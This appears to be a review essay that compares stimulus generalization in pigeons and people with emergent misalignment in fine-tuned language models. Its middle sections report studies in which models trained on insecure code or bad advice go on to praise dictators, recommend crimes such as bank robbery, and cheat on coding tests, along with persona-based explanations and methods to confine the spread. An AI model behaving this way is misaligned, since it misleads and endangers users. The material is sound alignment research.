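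If a mixture of rules can produce a peak shift on average, as the experiment by Lee, Hayes and Lovibond suggests, then a peak shift in a group of people is not good evidence for an associative process. People who respond by similarity may also be reasoning, but with a different hypothesis, since "the closer to the shocked color, the more likely the shock" is itself a rule that people can state.

In *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization*, Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues found that people's peak shift shrank as the two training stimuli became more alike, in contrast to similar studies in animals. This fits poorly with both a purely associative account and the idea that difficulty brings out an animal-like process in people. On that idea, a hard discrimination keeps people from finding the rule, so similarity should have more influence and peak shift should increase.

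The allergy experiment is the strongest evidence that shared features do not explain all human generalization, because the people who used the rule gave the opposite answer to the one expected from shared features. The experiment does not show whether the people who responded by features were forming associations, as a rat does, or following a simpler rule.

### Predicting a gradient from a representation

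Whichever view is right, one trained case can affect situations that look and sound nothing like it if the person represents them all under one concept or rule. As with the insecure code, the training may not determine which one the person uses. In the first experiment by Lee, Hayes and Lovibond, 73 people learned about a single blue-green circle that usually came with a snack from a vending machine. One color can't show whether greener or bluer is better, yet 43 people reported a rule with a direction, 35 favoring greener and 8 favoring bluer. More may have favored greener because many participants associated green with "go".

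To predict generalization, we therefore need evidence about the representation from outside the generalization test. Otherwise the explanation is circular, since we could always say that a response spread because the person saw the two things as alike. Smith's word associations are one source of such evidence, since other people can supply them before any conditioning. Another is the person's own description of the rule, ideally collected before the test. Even a good measure can become inaccurate if the representation later changes, as it would have for the students who discovered the color difference halfway through.

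If a language model represents insecure code and dangerous medical advice as two ways of harming a user, fine-tuning it on the code could likewise change its medical answers. To test this, a researcher would need to measure how close the two are in the model's own representations.

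## How far a behavior spreads in fine-tuned language models

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Every example taught the same behavior and none showed normal behavior on other subjects, so in conditioning terms the training had an S+ but no S−. In this original case of emergent misalignment, the model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects.

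Betley's team had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent of answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. Most answers were therefore not misaligned, and the apparent breadth of the behavior depended heavily on the choice of questions.

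The team also trained a model on the same kind of flawed code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the flaws alone can't explain the spread. But this difference does not appear in every model. When Nadaf trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each dataset, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the educational version.

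Experts failed to predict the original result in a pre-registered survey, according to Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and then wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight domains other than code, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on incorrect answers in any of these domains produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. For example, one model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

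Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the effect is not simply the loss of earlier safety training. It also appeared after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, even though a reward carries much less information than a written answer.

### A gradient in the model's activations

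These rates show that the behavior spread, but a gradient also requires a measure of the distance between prompts. As a network processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. Two prompts with similar activations are close together in the network's representation, even if they look different to a person.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used these distances to predict where harmful answers would appear:

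1. They ran the training prompts through the original model and averaged the activations at one of its middle layers. This average, the centroid, marks the center of the training data.
2. They ran 822 test prompts, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, through the same model. The distance of each from the centroid was 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists of activations.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the harmful data, gave it the test prompts, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.
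4. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and compared each group's distance with its average score.

Li and colleagues tested whether answers became less harmful as prompts got further from the training data. They used 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the datasets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Harmfulness fell with distance in all 12. The average Spearman correlation between the two was −0.73, where −1 would mean that ranking the prompts by harmfulness exactly reversed their ranking by distance. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the training.

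This is the nearest counterpart so far to the gradients that Guttman and Kalish measured in pigeons. It also avoids the problem of circularity in explanations by similarity, because Li and colleagues measured the distances before the harmful training and without looking at the answers.

The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, although many other layers also gave negative correlations. Averaging over groups of prompts also hides variation among individual prompts, so distance is likely to predict a single answer less well. The scores are also noisy. On 200 answers that people also rated, the correlation between the human scores and the judge's was about 0.6.

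In three of the four datasets, distance from the data was confounded with how open-ended the prompt was. Open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice, leave more room for a harmful answer than requests to translate a sentence, and they tended to lie closer to the medical, financial and sports data. Harmfulness might therefore fall with distance because the distant prompts left less room for harm. Open-endedness and distance had no strong relationship for insecure code, so the four insecure-code models provide the cleanest evidence.

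The results also do not test Shepard's law, because a Spearman correlation is −1 for any curve that keeps falling, whether it is exponential, straight or bell-shaped. The angle between activations also may not correspond to distance in Shepard's psychological space. The animal and network findings are similar, but there is no evidence yet that animals and networks share a learning rule.

Distance also fails to predict how harmful the answers will be when a question's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of eight of Betley's questions. This greatly changed how harmful the answers were, but the correlation between harmfulness and distance was only −0.06, −0.10 and −0.12 in three models. Results were similarly poor for paraphrases. Li and colleagues got better correlations, between 0.33 and 0.75, with a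 direction in activation space fitted to the trained model's harmfulness scores. However, those scores must come from a model that has already had the harmful training, so a developer can't use this method to predict harmful answers beforehand.

### The format of the training data

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements affect their eligibility to donate blood, and the assistant wrongly says that both rule out donating for six months. The code version puts the same bad advice into a programming task. They reformatted a set of odd aesthetic preferences in a similar way, and turned the insecure code into requests for advice. On average, misalignment was 52.5 percent lower with the code format than with the advice or chat format.

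Betley's test questions are conversational, so training data formatted as code resemble them less, and a generalization gradient would predict less spread. The change of format may also have affected how well the models learned the bad advice.

Format also mattered in an experiment with human-written text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned models on web documents about villains and domination. The documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did.

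A comparable effect can occur within a prompt, where no weights change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers, either as examples of how an assistant replies or as documents to consult. Misalignment on other questions was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the answers were presented as examples. Several other models showed no difference between the two presentations.

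### Predicting individual questions

Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment varies greatly from one question to another, and then tried to predict this variation from the model's activations before fine-tuning. They reduced the activations for each question to 150 numbers and fitted a regression to the scores the model received after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores.

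Some of this success may have little to do with generalization from the training data, because many models give harmful answers to some of the questions. Scores after fine-tuning correlated at about 0.3 on average with those of the pre-trained model, an earlier version without safety training.

In another analysis, which bears more directly on distance, Zhang and colleagues compared how fine-tuning changed the activations for training and test prompts. The changes were more similar for test prompts that had overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning. At a middle layer, overlap with the training prompts explained about 84 percent of the variation in similarity, while overlap with random directions explained 3 percent. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26 percent. These analyses covered just three combinations of model, training data and test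 questions, all with Qwen models.

### How much is learned and how far it spreads

A low rate of harm outside the training domain can mean that a model confined the behavior, or that it barely learned the behavior at all. The same problem makes animal researchers distinguish absolute from relative gradients. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, addressed it by comparing the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain, p_in, with the rate in another domain, p_out. Across five models and many training settings, the rates followed

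Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 16 percent becomes −1, 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. The slope β shows how quickly the behavior grows elsewhere as it grows in the training domain. As an invented example, take α = −0.5 and β = 0.8. A model that gives unsafe medical answers 16 percent of the time would then give unsafe answers in the other domain about 10 percent of the time. At 50 percent the figure would be 31, and at 84 percent it would be 62.

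Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual limits on the size of weight updates mostly moved models along the same line, reducing the spread mainly by weakening the behavior everywhere. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice, so models could still learn the behavior well in its own domain while showing less of it elsewhere. It did not do this for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, which appeared about as often in new domains as in the training domain.

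A line fitted to four models also gave useful predictions for the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. A developer who already has the line for a pair of domains could therefore test a model in the training domain and estimate how far the behavior spreads to the other.

### Why training finds the broad solution

A learner that followed the size principle would become more confident with each bad medical answer that the lesson was to answer badly only about medicine, because none of the thousands of examples came from another subject. Fine-tuned models often learn a broader lesson instead. Soligo and colleagues investigated whether these models can learn the narrow lesson at all.

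Mixing good advice on other subjects into the data did not work, so Soligo and colleagues penalized changes in the model's behavior outside the training domain. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the original model gives answer y a probability p(y) and the trained model gives it q(y), one form of the divergence is

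KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

summed over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. For example, suppose the original model gives a safe answer with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01. If training moves both to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.64. The total loss is then

loss = loss on bad medical answers + λ × KL on other subjects,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can reduce the first term by giving bad medical advice, but it pays for any change in its answers about, say, finance.

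With this penalty, models did learn the narrow behavior. The network can therefore confine bad advice to medicine, but ordinary fine-tuning tends to spread it to other subjects. The penalty provides information about how to behave on those subjects, which Betley's training lacked.

Soligo and colleagues then found that the general solution was the more efficient of the two, in that it achieved a lower loss on the training data with a smaller change to the model. It was also more stable, since random disturbances to the learned change raised its loss less. For a change of a given size, it had more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text, which suggests that it uses a distinction already important to the model's predictions.

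The general solution's lower loss is surprising because the training data contain only medical questions, on which the general and narrow solutions should behave identically. One possible explanation is that a model with the narrow solution must also learn to recognize medical questions, and its loss rises whenever it fails to recognize one.

Suppose the general model gives the wanted bad answer with probability 0.9 on every question. Its average loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The conditional model does equally well on 99 percent of the questions but fails to recognize the other 1 percent as medical, where it gives the bad answer with probability 0.001. The loss on each of those questions is about 6.9, which raises the conditional model's average loss to 0.173, almost two thirds higher than the general model's.

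This explanation is plausible but not established. Language models are good at recognizing medical questions, so the failures might be too rare to matter. If the explanation is right, models with the narrow behavior should do worst on borderline cases, such as a question about jaw pain that could belong to medicine or dentistry. It also doesn't show why models would so easily learn to give bad advice about everything.

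Other changes to training have not provided an easy way to prevent this spread. Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell while training a model on risky financial advice. Lower training loss generally went with more misalignment elsewhere. On test sets of at least 200 questions, no run beat another by more than about 4 points out of 100 on alignment while also having a lower training loss.

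The measures of efficiency and stability describe solutions that researchers have already found. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a strong theoretical basis for the measures and have not tested them as predictors. A developer can't yet use the measures to predict which of two lessons a model will learn.

### The persona account

A popular explanation for why the broad solution is so easy to reach is that language models learn to imitate many characters, or personas, from their pre-training text. A persona here is a consistent pattern of behavior that a short description can capture. Later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. As *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes this account, insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model toward such characters.

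Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into components that are each active on only some texts. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and found the ten components, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the strongest one, which they called a "toxic persona", to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Vetter and colleagues got misalignment rates of up to 62 percent by adding single components of this kind to models without harmful training.

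Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning needs a structure like this. Qwen2.5-14B processed the same text after an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and Nadaf computed the difference in its activations. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code. When Nadaf removed the part they shared from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared part to the original model's activations made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

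This is good evidence that the structure plays a causal role in that model. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment does not show that a developer can keep a trained behavior while preventing its spread.

### Findings that separate the two accounts

If fine-tuning simply switched on a malicious persona for every question, harmfulness should not depend on how close a question is to the training data. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models under prompts that either told the model to be evil or gave it eight examples of evil answers. The table shows the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure code, measured on 2,000 prompts.

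| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Only fine-tuning produced a clear decline with distance in all four models, so a uniform switch of persona can't be the whole explanation. But the averages make this evidence look more decisive than it is, because in Olmo the instruction to be evil produced as strong a decline as fine-tuning did. The persona account could also still be right if fine-tuning shifts the persona only partly and the shift shows most on questions that resemble the training data.

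The accounts also differ on whether all harmful datasets should push a model in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues found that they do when they compared activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The directions they extracted from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Li and colleagues found similar agreement (0.77) between Olmo models trained on medical and on financial advice, but almost none (−0.04) between models trained on medical advice and on insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, whereas removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 percent. These results do not fit the idea that every misaligned model shares a single direction.

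However, distance alone does not explain why the answers resemble those of a stock villain. A gradient describes where a response appears and how strong it is, but not why a different and more extreme response should appear. The persona account explains this better.

Another of Nadaf's results fits either account. Splitting a fixed amount of bad data across four subjects produced more broad misalignment than expected from merging separately trained models. In Tenenbaum and Griffiths's theory, varied examples widen generalization. Varied examples also make a generally malicious source more plausible than one with a fault in a single subject.

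The two accounts can fit together if some training contexts are nearer to the default persona than others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Behaviors trained under more distant prompts stayed more confined to those prompts, and the correlation between distance and confinement averaged 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

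Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it did by default, and then trained it to cheat under that prompt. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others. The first step eliminated this difference. A KL penalty on the default behavior made the trained behavior spread less. In a model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

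These experiments suggest that distance from the default persona contributes to narrow learning and doesn't just correlate with it. But they varied the system prompt and kept the kind of task the same, whereas in Betley's model a behavior spread from code to questions about politics and crime. Whether distance from the default persona also predicts spread across tasks remains untested.

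## How training with contrasting stimuli narrows a response

The models that Betley's team trained on insecure code had an S+ but no S−. Jenkins and Harrison (1960) tested how much an S− matters in training pigeons. The pigeons pecked a lit key for food while a 1,000-hertz tone sounded. Some heard the tone throughout every session, so nothing contrasted with it. Others got food for pecking during the tone but not during silence. Jenkins and Harrison then stopped the food and played all the pigeons tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz.

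The pigeons that had heard the tone all the time pecked at nearly the same rate whatever the pitch, so their gradient was almost flat. Those trained with silence as the S− pecked fastest at 1,000 hertz and more slowly the further a tone was from that pitch. In a 1962 follow-up, Jenkins and Harrison used a 950-hertz tone as the S−, which produced the steepest gradient of the three.

Training pigeons to tell a tone from silence also made them respond differently to different tones. This is surprising, because a pigeon can tell a tone from silence without noticing its pitch, and nothing in the training discouraged pecking at a 2,000-hertz tone.

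The flat gradient does not mean that pigeons are poor at hearing pitch, since they can learn to tell 1,000 hertz from 950.

### Does a gradient require contrast?

Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade argued in 1946 that a stimulus dimension such as pitch controls behavior only after an animal has experienced different outcomes at different points along it. According to Collins (1974), in *Generalization and Decision Theory*, they thought a response spreads because the animal fails to discriminate the new stimulus from the trained one, and they predicted no gradient without some discrimination training, whether deliberate or accidental.

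Clark Hull took the opposite view in his 1943 theory of learning. He held that reinforcement strengthens the response to the trained stimulus and, to a lesser degree, to similar stimuli. If so, the generalization gradient should exist from the start, and training with contrasting stimuli should only reshape it.

Guttman and Kalish's results seem to favor Hull, because each of their pigeons trained with only one color but still produced a sloped gradient. Lashley and Wade had suspected that the test might create the slope, since it is often the animal's first chance to compare stimuli. But Collins points out that Guttman and Kalish's gradients kept essentially the same shape through long testing without food. Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons also heard many tones without food during the test, and those trained without an S− still had a nearly flat gradient. Other experiments have found that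 testing can steepen a gradient, but it probably doesn't create one.

A supporter of Lashley and Wade could reply that Guttman and Kalish's pigeons did have an S−. Pecking the lit key brought food, while pecking the dark wall around it never did. That resembles training with a tone and silence, with colored light in place of the tone. This reply is hard to refute because an animal meets so many contrasts before and during any experiment that a supporter can nearly always point to one.

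Other evidence seems more favorable to Lashley and Wade. Animals that responded to avoid a shock, rather than to get food, showed flat gradients before discrimination training and the usual sloped gradients afterward.

However, a flat gradient can have another cause. Rudolph and Van Houten (1977), in *Auditory stimulus control in pigeons*, trained pigeons with a 1,000-hertz tone and either a lit key or a dark chamber. The pigeons with the lit key had rather shallow gradients, much like Jenkins and Harrison's, while those in the dark had steeper ones. The light had evidently overshadowed the tone, keeping it from gaining control. Darkness gave the pigeons no extra experience with other tones, so contrast between pitches can't easily explain the steeper gradients.

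The strong claim, that no gradient can exist without differential experience, is therefore either wrong or nearly impossible to test. But good evidence supports a weaker claim, that an S− makes a slope much more likely and usually steeper. Without an S−, the slope depends on what other cues are present and may be close to zero.

### Hanson's peak shift

An S− can also shift the strongest response to a stimulus beyond S+, on the side away from S−, an effect called peak shift. Hanson (1959) trained pigeons to peck a green key of 550 nanometers for food. One group sometimes saw a slightly yellower green key, of 570 nanometers, and got no food for pecking it. A control group saw only the 550-nanometer key. Staddon reports in *Stimulus Control and Performance* that the control group's gradient peaked at 550 nanometers, while the gradient of the group with an S− peaked at about 540, a color it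 had never seen in training.

The shift appears even when S− is not shown again during the test. Stevenson (1966) trained 24 pigeons with an S− of 574 nanometers and then tested some of them only with colors around S+. Their pecking peaked at 538 and 544 nanometers rather than at 550. Since these pigeons did not see S− during the test, the training must have changed how they responded to colors near S+.

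### Spence's two gradients

Kenneth Spence proposed a theory that implies such a shift in 1937, more than twenty years before Hanson measured it. He was trying to explain transposition, in which an animal that has learned to choose the larger of two squares often chooses a still larger square over the one that earned it food. Gestalt psychologists such as Wolfgang Köhler took this to mean that the animal had learned the relation "larger" rather than a response to a particular square. Spence wanted to explain transposition without assuming that animals grasp relations.

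In Spence's theory, each reinforced response adds excitation (a tendency to respond) centered on S+, and each unreinforced response adds inhibition (a tendency not to respond) centered on S−. Both spread to neighboring stimuli, and the animal's net tendency to respond is the excitation minus the inhibition. *Gradual Versus Sudden Solutions to Discrimination Problems* (Spence, 1938) describes learning as complete when the difference in this tendency between S+ and S− is large enough to outweigh any other differences in the situation, such as the animal's preference for one food box over another. Spence thought this gradual process might also account for apparently sudden solutions, and objected that calling them insight was "merely to restate the problem in new terms".

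A calculation with Hanson's wavelengths shows how subtraction moves the peak. Suppose that both gradients are bell-shaped and equally wide, with a height of 100 for excitation at 550 nanometers and 60 for inhibition at 570. At wavelength u, the tendency to respond is

net(u) = 100 exp(−(u − 550)²/800) − 60 exp(−(u − 570)²/800).

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
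| 530 | 61 | 8 | 53 |
| 540 | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 550 (S+) | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 560 | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 570 (S−) | 61 | 60 | 1 |

Excitation is highest at S+, but S+ is close enough to S− that inhibition subtracts 36 units. At 540 nanometers, excitation is 12 units lower than at S+ and inhibition is 17 units lower, so the net tendency to respond is 5 units higher.

Spence's theory and a purely relational one also predict different choices. An animal that had learned "choose the greener" should prefer 540 nm to 550 nm, and 530 nm to 540 nm. Spence's theory predicts a preference for 540 nm in both cases, because the net tendency to respond falls again beyond the peak. Hanson's gradient did fall again, so his pigeons were not simply responding more the greener the light was. Some people in Lee, Hayes and Lovibond's experiment did respond that way.

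Subtraction does not always move the peak. If both gradients were exponential, like Shepard's, and equally wide, each step beyond S+ would reduce excitation, inhibition and the difference between them by the same proportion, so the peak would stay at S+. Spence's account therefore works best if gradients are rounded at the top, as Ghirlanda and Enquist found they usually are.

Honig and colleagues (1963) measured inhibition by using a blank white key as S+ and a vertical black line on the key as S−. A blank key has no tilt, so tilting the line moved it away from S− without moving it closer to S+. The pigeons pecked least at the vertical line and more as the line tilted away from vertical. When Honig and colleagues swapped S+ and S−, the gradient had its usual peak and was somewhat steeper. The inhibitory gradients that Jenkins and Harrison measured with tones were also broad and shallow,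 according to Behaviorist Book Club's *Generalization gradients of inhibition following auditory discrimination learning*, a web page about their 1962 paper.

### Where subtraction fails

Subtraction fails most obviously at predicting response rates. It can only lower a response, and in the table the response to S+ drops from 100 to 64. But Hanson's pigeons trained with an S− pecked much more at S+ and around the new peak than the control group did.

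Reynolds had found a similar increase, called behavioral contrast, in a simpler experiment in 1961. He alternated a red and a green key every 60 seconds, and pecking either one brought food on the same schedule. When he stopped the food for green, pecking at green fell and pecking at red rose, although the schedule for red had not changed.

Staddon explains the increase by competition for time. A hungry pigeon in a box also paces and turns around, and the more it does these things, the less attractive they become. Once green no longer brings food, the pigeon can do them during green, which leaves more time for pecking during red. Hinson and Staddon compared rats that had a running wheel with rats that did not. When one of two signals stopped bringing food, the rats with a wheel ran more during that signal and pressed the lever much less. The rats without one kept pressing, presumably because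 they had little else to do. They could tell the signals apart, but their behavior hardly showed it.

Staddon's formula for the gradient after discrimination training is

x(u) = A₁S(u₀, u) − A₂S(u₁, u) + A₃.

Here x is the rate of responding to stimulus u, and S is a similarity between 0 and 1. S+ is at u₀ and S− is at u₁. The constants A₁, A₂ and A₃ depend on how strongly the stimuli encourage each activity and how much the activities interfere with one another. The formula keeps Spence's subtraction, but the term it subtracts comes from other activities that S− encourages. It can therefore produce a peak that is both shifted and higher. Staddon acknowledges that the simple sums behind the formula are probably only approximations.

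Other findings are harder to fit to any smooth inhibitory gradient around S−. Spence's theory predicts that responding should fall most at S−, but Collins notes that it has sometimes fallen most at S+. Essock and Blough (1977), in *Effects of stimulus spacing on steady state gradients of inhibitory stimulus control*, examined a different problem. When pigeons get food for pecking at many wavelengths but not at one of them, they peck faster at wavelengths near the S− than at distant ones, although inhibition spreading from S− should slow pecking most at the nearest wavelengths. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, adding the excitatory and inhibitory gradients also left large errors in predicting how ants trained to discriminate odors would respond.

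It is also unclear whether a pigeon's tendency to respond takes intermediate values. Like Blough, Collins found that changing the color altered how much of the time pigeons pecked but hardly altered the rhythm of their pecking. When a peak shift occurred, the pigeons pecked in this rhythm more often at the neighboring color than at S+. Collins took this as support for a view close to Lashley and Wade's, that the animal repeatedly decides whether to treat a stimulus as S+. If so, excitation and inhibition may be good for calculating the average response without describing what happens at any given moment.

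Spence's theory implied the correct direction of the shift before anyone had measured it, but it predicts the strength of the response much less accurately.

### Near and distant S−

In Spence's theory, a distant S− narrows a response less than a near one for two reasons. Suppose S− is at 590 nanometers instead of 570, with everything else as in the table. Only 14 units of excitation reach it, so the pigeon seldom pecks there and needs just 14 units of inhibition to stop. Very little of that inhibition spreads as far as S+. The net tendencies from 530 to 570 nanometers become 61, 87, 98, 84 and 53, almost the same as with no S−.

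Responding at 560 nanometers is 88 percent of responding at S+ without any S−, 86 percent with the distant S−, and 55 percent with the near S−. Both pigeons trained with an S− would stop pecking at it, so they would seem to have learned equally well if tested only with S+ and S−.

Hanson's results fit this part of the theory. He gave other groups an S− at 555, 560 or 590 nanometers, and the closer S− was to S+, the further the peak moved from S+.

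The narrowing may also occur on only one side. In the example with the near S−, responding at 530 nanometers is 83 percent of responding at S+, up from 61 percent without an S−. Relative to responding at S+, the response has narrowed on the side near S− and broadened on the other. An experimenter who wants to confine a response on both sides therefore needs an S− on each side. *When time matters* explains that two inhibitory gradients at equal distances from S+ should cancel each other's effect on the peak's position.

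Training with a stimulus far from S+ can increase responding around that stimulus if it still brings some food. In part of Collins's experiment, pecking at S− brought food about a fifth as often as pecking at S+. The gradient rose around S− when S− was far from S+ and dipped there when it was close. A distant stimulus with occasional food may act as a weak second S+, while comparison with S+ may reduce responding to a near one.

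A nearer S− does not always narrow a response more. In *Discrimination training affects stimulus generalization in mice during Pavlovian eyeblink conditioning*, mice learned to close an eyelid to one tone and not to another that was 0.15 to 1.32 octaves lower. A wider gap made the response fall more steeply toward lower tones, the opposite of what Spence's theory implies, possibly because the mice had trouble telling the closest tones apart. An S− can do little to confine a response if the animal confuses it with S+, so the most useful S− may be the nearest one that the animal can still learn to distinguish.

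### The length and timing of training

More discrimination training generally sharpens the effect of an S−. Behaviorist Book Club reprints the abstract of an experiment in which five groups of pigeons first earned food by pecking a blank white key. They then had 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sessions in which a black vertical line on the key was the S−. The relative inhibitory gradient became steeper with more sessions, but the absolute gradient was reliably different from flat only after at least four. Extra training with S+ alone, by contrast, strengthens a response without confining it.

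Some effects of an S− may not last. In an experiment published in 1966, the peak shift disappeared after extended training. Hearst (1971) trained pigeons to discriminate a tilted line from a blank key or from a line with a different tilt (*Contrast and Stimulus Generalization Following Prolonged Discrimination Training*). Behaviorist Book Club's summary of the paper reports that gradients were steep even after 64 sessions. The two results are compatible, since the peak can return to S+ while the sides of the gradient remain steep.

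Some effects of discrimination training also depend on how often the stimuli alternate. Reynolds's two colors alternated every minute. If an experimenter instead presents S+ for an hour a day over several days, then S− for a similar period, and then S+ again, the pigeons still learn when to peck. But according to Staddon, they show no behavioral contrast, peak shift, or inhibitory gradient around S−.

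Herbert Terrace found a way to teach pigeons a discrimination with hardly any mistakes. He first trained them to peck a key with a white vertical line. He then darkened the key briefly, and most of the pigeons never pecked it while it was dark. He gradually made these periods longer and added a color to the key. The pigeons learned to turn away as soon as the line went off.

These pigeons discriminated very well despite having made almost no unreinforced responses. Spence's theory does not easily explain this, because it holds that inhibition comes from such responses. The pigeons also showed neither behavioral contrast nor an inhibitory gradient. When Terrace varied the color of S−, they hardly pecked at any of the new colors, whereas pigeons with ordinary discrimination training usually start pecking again as the stimulus moves away from S−.

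## Which cue gains control, and how one cue switches another on

The S+ and S− in discrimination training often differ in more than one way. In 1961 Reynolds taught two pigeons to tell a white triangle on a red background from a white circle on a green one. The birds could use the color, the shape or both. A later test showed that only color controlled one pigeon's pecking and only shape controlled the other's.

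Vom Saal (1967), in *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*, points out that the two birds may have been born more sensitive to different features. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change which cue gains control by changing the training. Fine-tuning raises the same problem, because the prompts in a training set often share a subject, a format and a style, and any of these could come to control the new behavior.

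### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule for how cues that occur together divide the credit for an outcome. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

- V is the cue's associative strength, which determines how strongly the animal responds to it, and ΔV is the change in V on that trial.
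- α is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- β is a learning rate, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the reinforcer.
- λ is the greatest total strength that the reinforcer can support. In the examples below it is 1 when food comes and 0 when it doesn't.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the cues together predicted. Suppose a light comes before food and αβ is 0.2. The light's strength rises from 0 to 0.2 on the first trial, then to 0.36 and 0.49 on the next two, and levels off near 1 as the food becomes less surprising.

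Earlier theories compared λ with the strength of each cue by itself. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call the use of the total strength of all the cues present by far the rule's most important feature, because it makes learning about one cue depend on the others. Using the total also allows strengths below zero. If a light has a strength of 1 and then appears with a new buzzer and no food, the error is −1 and the buzzer's strength becomes negative. The buzzer will then reduce responding to other cues for the same food.

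The Rescorla–Wagner rule is also a way to train a very simple network. Braun (2020), in *Lecture 9*, writes the prediction as v = w · u, where w holds the weights and each input in u is 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent. If the loss is ½(λ − v)², the gradient for the weight of each cue present is −(λ − v). A gradient descent step of size αβ therefore changes that weight by αβ(λ − v), the same change the rule gives.

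A language model uses a different loss, −log p, but the error has a similar form. If a single output unit turns a weighted sum of features into a probability p, a step on this loss changes each active feature's weight in proportion to 1 − p. Once some features make the wanted answer likely, the others gain little weight. This follows mathematically for one layer with fixed features, but fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers too, which changes the features. Experiments are needed to test whether the whole model follows the same rule.

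### Overshadowing and blocking

When two cues always appear together before food, the same prediction error updates both on every trial, so each gains strength in proportion to its salience. Learning stops when their strengths add up to 1. If a tone and a light are equally salient, both end at 0.5. If the light is three times as salient, it ends at 0.75 and the tone at 0.25. The tone would have reached 1 if trained alone, and its weaker learning alongside the light is called overshadowing.

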